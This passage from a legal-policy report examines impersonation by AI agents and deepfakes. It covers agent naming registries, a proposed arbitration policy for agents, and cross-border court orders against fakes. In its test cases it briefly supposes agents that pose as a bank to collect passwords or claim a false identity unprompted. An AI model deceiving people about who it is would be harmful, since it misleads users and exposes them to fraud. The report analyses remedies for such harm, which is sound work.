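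CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* draws attention to the domain industry's commercial interest in these schemes. Companies that sell names gain from a rule that every agent needs one, but much less from resolving disputes over names. That may be why the proposals cover certificates thoroughly but barely address disputes. If several schemes survive, a victim might have to file a separate complaint under each.

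### The Model Context Protocol registry

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data through programs called servers. A server that falsely appeared to belong to a bank could collect whatever the bank's customers' agents sent it. The official MCP Registry, which Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft support, lists publicly available servers and is still in preview.

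A publisher has to prove control of a domain or of an account on GitHub, the code-sharing site. The server's name then begins with that domain in reverse or with the account name, for example com.example/server or io.github.alice/weather-server. This stops a stranger from publishing under a bank's domain, but not from opening a GitHub account with a name that resembles the bank's. Singh reports in *The State of MCP Registries* that typosquatting, the use of near-identical names to catch people who misread or mistype, remains a problem despite these checks.

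The MCP Registry's *Moderation Policy* covers illegal content, malware, spam and servers that do not work. It does not mention impersonation or trademarks, though a victim could argue that a fraudulent server is illegal or malicious. The policy advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The registry's *Frequently Asked Questions* tell people to report a bad server to whichever service hosts its code, and also to open a public GitHub issue with a title that begins "Abuse report:". The maintainers set themselves no deadline. If they agree with a report, they mark the server as deleted, but its details normally remain available to other software, and marketplaces that copy the list decide for themselves whether to drop the server.

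A publisher who thinks the maintainers made a mistake can also open an issue on GitHub. This takes little effort and suits a volunteer project that mostly expects to deal with spam, but it is a weak basis for deciding which of two companies called Acme should have the name. A stronger procedure would need terms that bind publishers and require accurate contact details, and the MCP Registry's *Terms of Service* already do both.

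### A UDRP-style policy for agents

Agent registries and stores could use their terms to make every operator accept arbitration in advance, as domain registrars do with their customers. A policy for agents could keep the UDRP's three tests (resemblance, no legitimate interest and bad faith) but would have to change most of their content.

| Element | UDRP | Possible policy for agents |
|---|---|---|
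| Who has to comply | Anyone who registers a .com or similar name | Anyone who lists or names an agent with a participating registry, store or phone company |
| False identity | The domain name resembles a trademark | The agent presents itself as the complainant by its name, face, voice or answers |
| Excuse | A legitimate interest in the name | Permission, the operator's own name, or parody, criticism or news |
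| Bad faith | At registration and in use | Intent to deceive, or failure to correct the agent after a notice |
| Remedy | Cancellation or transfer | Correction, suspension or transfer |
| Reply | 20 days to respond, with the site still online | Five days to respond, with suspension first in urgent cases |
| False complaint | A public finding | A public finding and loss of a deposit |

The operator should be whoever chose the agent's name and instructions, not the company that trained the underlying model, which usually cannot know what its customers do with it. On a service like Character.AI, the operator is often an ordinary user, and the platform would carry out the panel's decision, as a domain registrar does. An outside panel matters most when the platform would otherwise judge a complaint about its own staff, as Meta would have with the Taylor Swift bots, which an employee operated.

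Complainants would not need a trademark, and a private person would only have to prove their identity. That check is stricter than the one in the American copyright procedure, and would stop some of the kind of impostors who abuse that procedure. Complainants would also submit transcripts of what the agent told people. Because AI makes transcripts easy to forge, the arbitration provider should hold its own test conversations, using accounts the operator cannot recognize. The operator's logs are better evidence. If the operator refused to supply them with users' details removed, the panel could accept the complainant's version of events.

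Bad faith is the hardest element to adapt. The UDRP's test for bad faith at registration would miss an agent that starts out honest and changes with a later software update. Courtney and colleagues mention a similar danger, that a supplier could pass a security audit and then quietly replace its model. The agent policy should therefore cover only current conduct. An operator who instructed the agent to pose as a bank is plainly in bad faith, but one whose agent invented the identity unprompted is not, at first. The provider would send the operator a notice with the transcripts, and an operator who then left the agent unchanged would be responsible for its later claims.

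This rule lets careless operators make one mistake without penalty, which will seem too generous to anyone the agent has already misled. But automatic liability for every false statement would make a small business responsible for a rare output that it didn't want and couldn't easily have prevented. UDRP panels have already held a registrant responsible for a website that an automatic tool built, so there is precedent for making operators answer for their software. The policy would require only a correction from an honest operator, though courts could still award damages.

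A short deadline can reduce the harm. If an agent asks for money, passwords or medical details, the provider could order its suspension within 24 hours on clear evidence, before hearing from the operator. The operator would then have five days to reply, and the agent would come back online automatically if no panel had ruled within another ten days. Under the NO FAKES bill, by contrast, restoration would be the platform's choice. In less urgent cases the agent would stay online until the decision. Operators should not have to reveal their address to the complainant, since some will be satirists or critics.

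A panel could reserve suspension for agents whose purpose is deception. If a useful agent sometimes claims to be a real person, the panel could instead give its operator 48 hours to change the agent's instructions. Transfer to the complainant makes sense only for an identifier that contains the complainant's name, such as a domain or a registry entry, because few victims would want to own the agent itself.

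To deter false complaints, the provider could hold a deposit of perhaps $500 from each complainant and pay it to the operator if the panel found that the complainant had lied. Holding the money in advance avoids the collection problem that discouraged WIPO and ICA's review team from making losers pay. A deposit would burden a poor victim more than a rich company, so the provider might waive it for individuals who pass an identity check and are complaining about the use of their own name. The filing fee would also have to be lower than WIPO's $1,500. A small charge on each listing could cover much of the cost of handling disputes.

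### Four test cases

Suppose an agent called Acme Bank Support appears in an agent store and asks customers for their passwords. Acme Bank files three transcripts, the provider obtains a fourth, and the store suspends the listing within a day. The operator never replies, and the panel makes the suspension permanent. The policy would work much faster than the UDRP, but it would give no remedy to customers who gave up their passwords before the complaint. Unless the store checks identities, the same operator can list "Acme Bank Help" the next morning, so a suspension should cover every agent on the operator's account.

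A comedian might make a bot that answers in the manner of a senator, with "parody" in its title. The label should count in the comedian's favor but can't settle the dispute, as Meta's "parody" bots showed. A better test is how the bot answers when a user sincerely asks whether it is the senator. A bot that stays in character for jokes but answers that question truthfully deceives hardly anyone. If it regularly insists on being the senator, the panel could order a correction and let the comedian keep the bot. The senator's staff might ask trick questions in hundreds of conversations until the bot claimed to be the senator, so the panel should use the logs or the provider's own tests to check how often the claim appears in ordinary conversations.

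A tax adviser named Taylor Swift might call an agent "Taylor Swift's assistant". A complaint from the singer should fail because the adviser has a legitimate reason to use the name, as under the UDRP, and the agent does not claim to speak for the singer. If users keep asking about concerts, the agent could explain whose assistant it is. An operator who refused to add this explanation after a notice would look less innocent. If the agent started selling concert tickets, the panel would have good evidence of an intent to deceive. The same approach can apply to two companies with the same name in different countries. Neither owns the name everywhere, and a short description beside each listing helps more than a transfer.

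Someone could download a free AI model, run it at home and have it pose as a secretary of state on Signal. The operator hasn't agreed to any registry's terms, so no dispute panel has power over the agent. The victim has to go to Signal, the phone company that issued the number, or a court. A dispute policy that depends on registry terms doesn't work at all against this operator, who also has the most reason to avoid registries.

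Registration could still make the self-hosted impostor less effective. If the genuine bank's agent always carried a verifiable name, a customer's own agent could refuse to deal with any bank that lacked one. Courtney and colleagues let each client choose how much to verify, at levels called Bronze, Silver and Gold, and a client making a $50,000 payment could reasonably insist on Gold. This protection suits dealings between software agents, but it doesn't help a person who won't check a certificate, such as a foreign minister listening to a voicemail.

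The tests also expose a problem with voluntary adoption. A store that adopted the policy would have to pay for it and remove some of its customers' agents, and the expelled operators could move to a store that hadn't adopted it. No organization can impose a policy on every agent store the way ICANN did on registrars, but Apple, Google and the largest AI companies could each adopt one for their own stores.

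### The 2017 plan for copyright arbitration

The domain industry has tried once before to extend the UDRP model beyond trademarks. In February 2017 the Domain Name Association, a trade group, proposed a Copyright Alternative Dispute Resolution Policy. It would have let copyright owners bring an arbitration case against the domain of a website devoted to piracy, even if the domain name itself infringed nothing. Doug Isenberg, the lawyer who runs GigaLaw, wrote in CircleID that the proposal was attractive because many hosting companies outside the United States ignore American copyright notices, and a pirate can easily defeat a notice with a counter-notice, which leaves the owner with an expensive lawsuit. Arbitration would also have spared registrars from judging copyright complaints themselves.

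The plan quickly met opposition. EFF reportedly called it "the very epitome of shadow regulation", meaning rules that private companies agree on among themselves without the public scrutiny a law would receive. A writer at the trade blog Domain Incite worried that it would favor copyright owners, and the Internet Commerce Association feared it would hurt the business of leasing domains. Isenberg thought the criticism was premature because the association behind the plan had published so few details.

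The plan's lack of detail was also a weakness. The policy was to apply where infringement was "pervasive" or was the domain's "primary purpose", but nobody had defined either term, chosen a body to run the cases or settled which companies would take part. The association shelved the plan the same month, saying that it wanted more time to consider the details. The Public Interest Registry, which runs .org, had just paused a similar plan. Neither organization needed anyone's permission to go ahead, so they evidently decided that the plans weren't worth the opposition.

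An agent policy would face some of the same objections, because panels would have to judge conduct, not just compare a name with a trademark, and the policy would rest on private contracts. But whether an agent falsely claims to be a particular bank is a narrower question than whether a website's use of films and music is lawful, and a bank or a private person can usually answer it from their own knowledge. Parody is the main exception, and a policy that covered it only with a vague phrase would probably meet the resistance that stopped the copyright plan. The sponsors would do better to publish the exceptions, the panel rules and the penalty for false complaints first, and to include performers, satirists and digital rights groups in the drafting.

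### Arbitration over digital personas

In The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Nick Chan proposes arbitration for disputes over people's likenesses. Chan directs the Hong Kong arbitration center of the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization, an intergovernmental body. Chan writes that unlicensed deepfakes threaten a global trade in licensed voices and faces, and presents the center as a neutral and cheaper alternative to suing in a foreign court. Courts in most countries would enforce its decisions under the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty on arbitration. Chan also wants to use AI tools to protect digital personas before a dispute arises.

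The proposal fits disputes between parties to a contract. Suppose an actor licenses a voice clone to an advertising agency in another country for one campaign, and the agency uses it in a second campaign. Their contract can name the Hong Kong center, and the actor can have the award enforced wherever the agency has assets. An arbitrator can also award money, which a UDRP panel cannot.

Arbitration is poorly suited to impersonation by strangers, although Chan mentions anonymous and overseas infringers among the problems it would address. It requires an agreement, and someone who clones a voice for a scam has not signed one with the victim. Under the New York Convention, a court can refuse to enforce an award if no valid agreement existed. The UDRP avoids this problem because registrars' contracts require domain holders to accept it. A center in Hong Kong could do the same for personas only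 if platforms, stores or registries wrote its rules into their terms. Chan, who has an interest in attracting cases to the center, does not report that any have agreed to do so.

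## Impersonators, platforms and victims in different countries

A fast procedure works across borders only if someone who controls the fake has to follow its decisions. Contracts make domain name arbitration decisions enforceable, and a platform can enforce its own decisions because it runs the service. Courts and regulators can enforce theirs because they can punish a company that does business in their country.

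### Contracts and platform rules

A UDRP decision works across borders without any court having to recognize it, and the complainant has already accepted a named court for any challenge. Dinwoodie (2026) explains in *Deepfakes and Private International Law* that most countries already agreed on the basics of copyright and trademark law when the internet arrived, so private systems like this one, whether run by arbitrators or platforms, could apply rules that people recognized nearly everywhere. No comparable agreement exists on faces and voices, so Dinwoodie expects conflicts between national laws to matter far more for deepfakes than they did for online copyright.

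A platform can remove a post worldwide, and usually does if the post breaks its own rules. If the post breaks one country's law, the platform may block it only there, which is called geoblocking. In February 2026 the yoga guru and businessman Swami Ramdev complained about AI fakes, some of which appeared to show him endorsing health products. According to the Delhi High Court's *Swami Ramdev v. John Doe(s) and Ors* (2026), he listed 16 accounts and 7 posts on X. X had suspended 14 of the accounts for breaking its terms, and users had deleted two of the posts. X defended the other seven items, mostly as satire. Meta's lawyer argued that the judge could not order worldwide blocking, because the court had yet to decide an appeal on that question.

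The suspensions did not depend on that appeal. Victims therefore often get a post removed in more countries by citing a platform's rules than by citing their own country's law, if the platform agrees that the post breaks them.

### Canada's worldwide order

The best-known worldwide order came from a dispute that resembles passing off. Equustek, a Canadian hardware company, accused its rival Datalink of using its trade secrets and misleading customers into thinking they were buying Equustek's products. According to *Google LLC v. Equustek Solutions Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2017), Datalink ignored several Canadian court orders in 2012 and fled the country, but kept selling online.

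Google removed more than 300 Datalink websites from its Canadian search results but refused to remove them elsewhere. Most of Datalink's sales were outside Canada, according to SCL's *Global Orders and Google Inc v Equustek Solutions Inc*. In June 2014 a British Columbia judge ordered Google to delist the sites worldwide, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order 7–2 in June 2017.

*The Unintended Equustek Effect* (Sookman, 2019) sets out the court's reasons. Canadian courts had power over Google, so they could tell it what to do with servers abroad. An order limited to Canada would not have stopped the harm. Google conceded that it could comply easily and that most countries would probably regard selling pirated products as wrong. The court added that Google could ask to have the order changed if it ever required Google to break another country's law.

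Google sued in California a month later. Equustek did not defend the case, and in November 2017 Judge Edward Davila blocked enforcement of the order in the United States. He held that Section 230 probably protected Google from liability for linking to other people's websites. He did not decide whether the order also violated the First Amendment or comity, the respect that courts owe to other countries.

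EFF's *US Federal Court Rejects Global Search Order* (2017) suggested that Google now had the evidence the Canadian court had invited it to bring. But in 2018 a British Columbia judge refused to cancel the order, finding that it did not violate Google's First Amendment rights. Davila's ruling meant that American courts would not enforce the order, but Google could still comply with it. Because Google did business in Canada and still risked punishment there, the American ruling had little practical effect.

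EFF warned of a race to the bottom, in which courts in countries with weak protection for speech would decide what everyone could read. Sookman, a Canadian lawyer, replies that the Equustek order only supported earlier rulings against a proven lawbreaker and followed established Canadian law. That is a good defense of the order, but a weaker one for similar orders against deepfakes, because the court relied partly on the fact that most countries would condemn what Datalink did. Most would also condemn a fake banker who steals passwords, but they disagree about a realistic fake of a politician.

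### Europe permits worldwide orders, and India has not decided

In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland*, an Austrian politician sued over a Facebook post that called her a "lousy traitor" and a "corrupt oaf". An Austrian court ordered Facebook to remove it, and Facebook blocked it in Austria. Austria's highest court then asked the EU's Court of Justice how far such an order could reach.

The Court ruled in October 2019 that a national judge may order a platform to remove the post, identical copies and versions with essentially the same meaning, as long as the platform does not have to assess the differences itself. EU law neither requires the order to apply worldwide nor prevents it from doing so, but judges must respect international law. According to its introduction, the Digital Services Act does not regulate the territorial scope of such orders.

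The Delhi High Court went further the same month, in an earlier case brought by Ramdev. He objected to a video that repeated allegations from the book *Godman to Tycoon*. The platforms were willing to block it in India but not elsewhere. Justice Prathiba Singh, who later wrote the order protecting Anil Kapoor, ruled that they had to disable material worldwide if it was uploaded from India, but only had to block it in India if it was uploaded from abroad.

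Her distinction gives an Indian court a strong claim over acts committed in India, but an uploader can evade it by using a server or connection that appears to be foreign. It also lets one country's defamation law decide what people elsewhere can watch.

Facebook appealed the order. Bar and Bench's *Global disabling of social media posts* reports that the appeal judges refused to suspend it but protected the companies from contempt proceedings while the case continued. Nearly seven years later the appeal was still undecided. In August 2026 YouTube told the court that, because of the pending case, it had withheld a video about Hindu deities only in India, according to LiveLaw's *Breaking News Alerts 11 August 2026* (2026). In Delhi, a platform can therefore treat worldwide removal as optional for now, even when the fake is obvious.

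### Australia's regulator against X

On 15 April 2024 an attacker stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel during a sermon in Sydney. The next day Australia's eSafety Commissioner, who can order platforms to remove extreme violence within 24 hours, sent X a notice listing 65 posts that contained an 11-second video of the attack. According to the eSafety Commissioner's *Applicant's submissions*, Meta and Reddit completely removed the posts they were asked about. X hid its posts from users in Australia.

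The video was genuine, but a regulator would face the same problem with an impersonation. Australians could get around the block with a VPN, a service that makes a user appear to be in another country, so the Commissioner asked for removal worldwide. The Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024) records that Justice Geoffrey Kennett first ordered X to hide the posts from everyone. On 13 May, after hearing both sides, he refused to extend that order.

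The statute required "all reasonable steps" to make the video inaccessible to users in Australia. Kennett accepted that X could legally delete the posts but said "this is not the test", according to The Nightly's *Aussie internet cop can't police the global web*. He reasoned that worldwide removal would let an Australian official decide what people in other countries could see, and that other countries would probably ignore the notice.

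The Canadian court had granted a worldwide order partly because Google could easily comply. The Australian statute concerned what Australians could see, whereas Datalink was harming Equustek through sales worldwide. A victim who wants worldwide removal therefore has a better argument if the fake does worldwide damage, for example by selling a fraudulent investment in the victim's name in 20 countries. The Commissioner dropped the case in June 2024, so no Australian court gave a final ruling.

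Days before the decision, Svantesson (2024) urged Australia in *Global content orders* to adopt a more sophisticated framework for deciding how far such orders should reach.

### New pressure on platforms since 2025

The SPEECH Act of 2010 bars American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that fall short of First Amendment standards. Since 2025 the US government has also tried to discourage foreign officials and campaigners from demanding that content be removed.

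In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreigners who censor Americans, including officials who demand that American platforms adopt worldwide moderation policies. In August, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson warned more than a dozen technology companies that censoring Americans to satisfy foreign laws could be an unfair or deceptive practice.

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because anyone could buy the blue check mark that users took as proof of identity. Later that month the US State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States, including a former EU commissioner and the two leaders of the victim support group HateAid. The government accused them of pressing American companies to suppress speech.

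These measures do not stop platforms from removing fraudulent fakes, or intimate images under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. But a platform that removes a post in the United States because a foreign authority demanded it now takes a legal and political risk, so it has good reason to geoblock the post or rely on its own rules instead. The measures probably matter most for political fakes, because fraud breaks nearly every platform's rules anyway.

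In September 2025 India's Karnataka High Court dismissed X's challenge to Sahyog, a government portal through which officials send platforms removal notices. X had argued that the portal let officials avoid the safeguards in India's formal blocking procedure. Justice M. Nagaprasanna held that the constitution guarantees free speech only to citizens, so X, an American company, could not rely on that guarantee. He also pointed out that X complies with removal requirements in the United States under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. X said it would appeal.

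The ruling made it riskier for platforms to refuse Indian officials' demands inside India, though it did not give those officials worldwide power. The three-hour deadline for formal government notices also leaves platforms little time to challenge one. The uploader, who may be an Indian citizen with free speech rights, is usually not involved.

### Whose law applies?

Suppose a seller in Brazil makes a fake video of a French actress recommending a face cream. An American platform hosts it, and people in France, Italy and the United States watch it. The actress has to find a court that can hear her case, and that court then has to decide which country's law applies. A French judge may end up applying foreign law.

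European courts favor the victim in deciding where a case can be heard. Treppoz (2026) explains in *Deepfakes and Private International Law* that someone whose personality rights are violated online can sue over all the damage in the country where they have their "center of interests", usually their home. They can also sue in any country where people can see the material, but only over the damage there. These EU rules apply when the defendant lives in the EU. For a defendant who lives in Brazil, a French court would use French rules, which Treppoz expects to lead to much the same result.

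The EU has no common rule on which country's law applies. In 1988 France's highest civil court heard a case about a French newspaper that had published photographs of Farah Diba, the last wife of the Shah of Iran, without permission. The newspaper argued that Iranian law gave her no right to object, but the court applied French law because the wrong had happened in France. It is less clear where an online wrong happens, but a French draft code would apply the law of the victim's center of interests.

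Italian courts apply the law of the victim's country of nationality to decide whether the victim has personality rights. Treppoz imagines a fake of the influencer Khaby Lame, who lives in Italy, and assumes that he has only Senegalese nationality. An Italian court could hear his whole claim but would have to decide under Senegalese law whether he had personality rights.

American law is harder for the actress to use. Ginsburg and Austin (2025) examine the possible claims in *Deepfakes in Domestic and International Perspective*. If she owned the copyright in the footage the seller copied, she could sue over harm in the United States but normally not over views elsewhere. A false endorsement claim under federal trademark law would require Americans to know who she is. *Abitron v. Hetronic*, a 2023 Supreme Court ruling, also limits that law to conduct in the United States, though advertising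 aimed at American customers from abroad may count.

She could instead claim under a state's right of publicity, but American courts often look to the law of the victim's home to decide whether a foreigner has that right. Princess Diana's representatives lost in California because she had lived in Britain, which did not recognize publicity rights after death. Dinwoodie calls choice of law in these cases "really a mess", and cautions that many of the rulings concerned dead celebrities, for whom a single home law is convenient. He thinks the law of the place most closely connected to the dispute may suit deepfakes better, with particular weight on where the damage occurred.

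| Court | Damage it could probably consider | Law it would probably apply |
|---|---|---|
| France, her home | Worldwide | French law |
| Italy | In Italy | French law on whether she has a right; Italian law on the consequences |
| United States | Mostly in the United States | Federal law; for a publicity claim, a state's law or French law |
| Brazil, the seller's home | Probably worldwide | Whatever Brazil's own rules select |

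The French court seems the best choice in theory because it could order worldwide removal. Treppoz considers that order strong if the victim can enforce it in the EU but possibly "quite weak" if she needs an American court to recognize it. The Brazilian seller may also ignore it. In practice, her best option is to enforce the order against the platform's European business.

The proposed NO FAKES Act might not help much with fakes from abroad. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. Ginsburg and Austin found that the 2025 version did not clearly cover making and sharing a fake abroad, and urged Congress to specify where the law applies. They suggest covering foreign distribution if someone made or first shared the fake in the United States. That would still leave out the Brazilian seller unless American views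 were enough for the law to apply. Dinwoodie warns that recent trademark rulings, which require both conduct and confusion in the United States, could make a law like NO FAKES "quite toothless" if courts applied the same approach.

A foreign victim may also struggle with the bill's definition, which covers only replicas that people can "readily" identify. Ginsburg and Austin ask who must be able to identify them. If the test is whether an ordinary American viewer would recognize the person, Professor David Taylor-Robinson might not be covered, even though his colleagues recognized him at once.

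### Choosing the strictest country

Suppose an American comedian posts a realistic fake, labeled as parody, of an Indian film star praising his own worst film. American law would probably protect the video. But the Delhi order for Anil Kapoor allowed satire only if it did not tarnish the person, and mocking a star's worst film could count as tarnishing. The star would have reason to sue in Delhi and ask for worldwide removal. If the platform complied everywhere, Americans would lose access to a video that was probably lawful in the United States.

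Ramdev's 2026 case could lead to the same conflict. X's lawyer said that some of the disputed posts answered Ramdev's own statements during the Covid-19 pandemic, when he called conventional medicine a "stupid and bankrupt science" and advertised a herbal product as a cure. India's Supreme Court later told him to refrain from such statements. A worldwide order could remove criticism of health claims that reached people far beyond India.

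The EU limits this kind of forum shopping. In a 1995 newspaper libel case, its Court of Justice ruled that courts outside the publisher's country could consider only local damage, partly to discourage claimants from flocking to British courts. It has since ruled that only a court with power over the whole dispute can order an online post removed, reasoning that a post cannot be taken down for readers in just one country. That reasoning is less convincing now that geoblocking can hide a post in a single country. A French resident can still use French law against a foreign satirist, but cannot pick the strictest EU country and demand full removal in its courts.

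No such rule binds courts outside the EU. Large platforms have offices and advertisers in many countries, so a celebrity with business interests in several of them may be able to choose where to sue, but an ordinary victim has no such choice because suing even once is expensive. Worldwide orders are easiest to justify against fakes that are illegal almost everywhere, such as financial fraud and sexual images made without consent. Geoblocking protects the victim less well, but it lets each country apply its own rules on parody.

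### Sites that answer to nobody

Some hosts ignore notices, have no assets in the victim's country and may not reveal who runs them. A victim then has to go to the companies that help people find, reach or pay the impersonator's site.

Search engines can delist a fake, which leaves it online but makes it harder to find. The Romanian website Globe24h published Canadian court decisions containing personal information and charged people to remove them. A Canadian court declared the site unlawful and ordered its operator to stop. Sookman explains that the declaration was useful even if the operator ignored it, because Google considers delisting requests based on such rulings, though it does not promise to grant them. Delisting works well against sites that people find by searching for a name, but does little against a link that a scammer sends by text message.

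**Internet providers.** More than fifty countries let courts order local internet providers to block websites, mostly for piracy. Ginsburg and Austin think the case for blocking is even stronger for sites that specialize in sexual deepfakes, because the victims are often ordinary people without other remedies. The United States has no comparable system in regular use, and earlier proposals met strong opposition. A block applies only in the country that ordered it, and users can get around it with a VPN. It usually affects the whole site, so it suits a site devoted to fakes but not a social network with a few of them. A site's foreign operator may never appear in court to object.

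An American court can act against any .com address, wherever the site is hosted, because the American company Verisign runs .com. The site's operator can move to a domain ending run from another country, but loses visitors who know only the old address.

**Payment and advertising companies.** Sites that sell fakes depend on payment companies to collect money. In December 2020, Visa and Mastercard stopped handling payments on Pornhub after reports that it hosted videos of rape and child sexual abuse. Within days, the site removed every video from unverified users, which was most of its library. In May 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing AI image models, banned models designed to reproduce real people, citing pressure from payment companies as well as new laws. Advertisers can also withdraw. WIPO runs a database of suspected piracy sites that advertising companies can check before placing ads,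 but it doesn't cover impersonation.

Hosting and security companies can take a site offline even faster by ending its service. Mr. Deepfakes, the best-known site for sexual deepfakes of celebrities, closed in May 2025 after a service provider it did not name cut it off. Its users could still share the videos elsewhere.

Payment companies are effective partly because they can act without a court order or proof that a particular item is illegal, but this also makes them dangerous to lawful sites. In July 2025 the game store Itch.io hid all its adult games from search, including lawful ones, after payment companies raised concerns. The games' developers could not send a counter-notice and had no contract with the payment companies.
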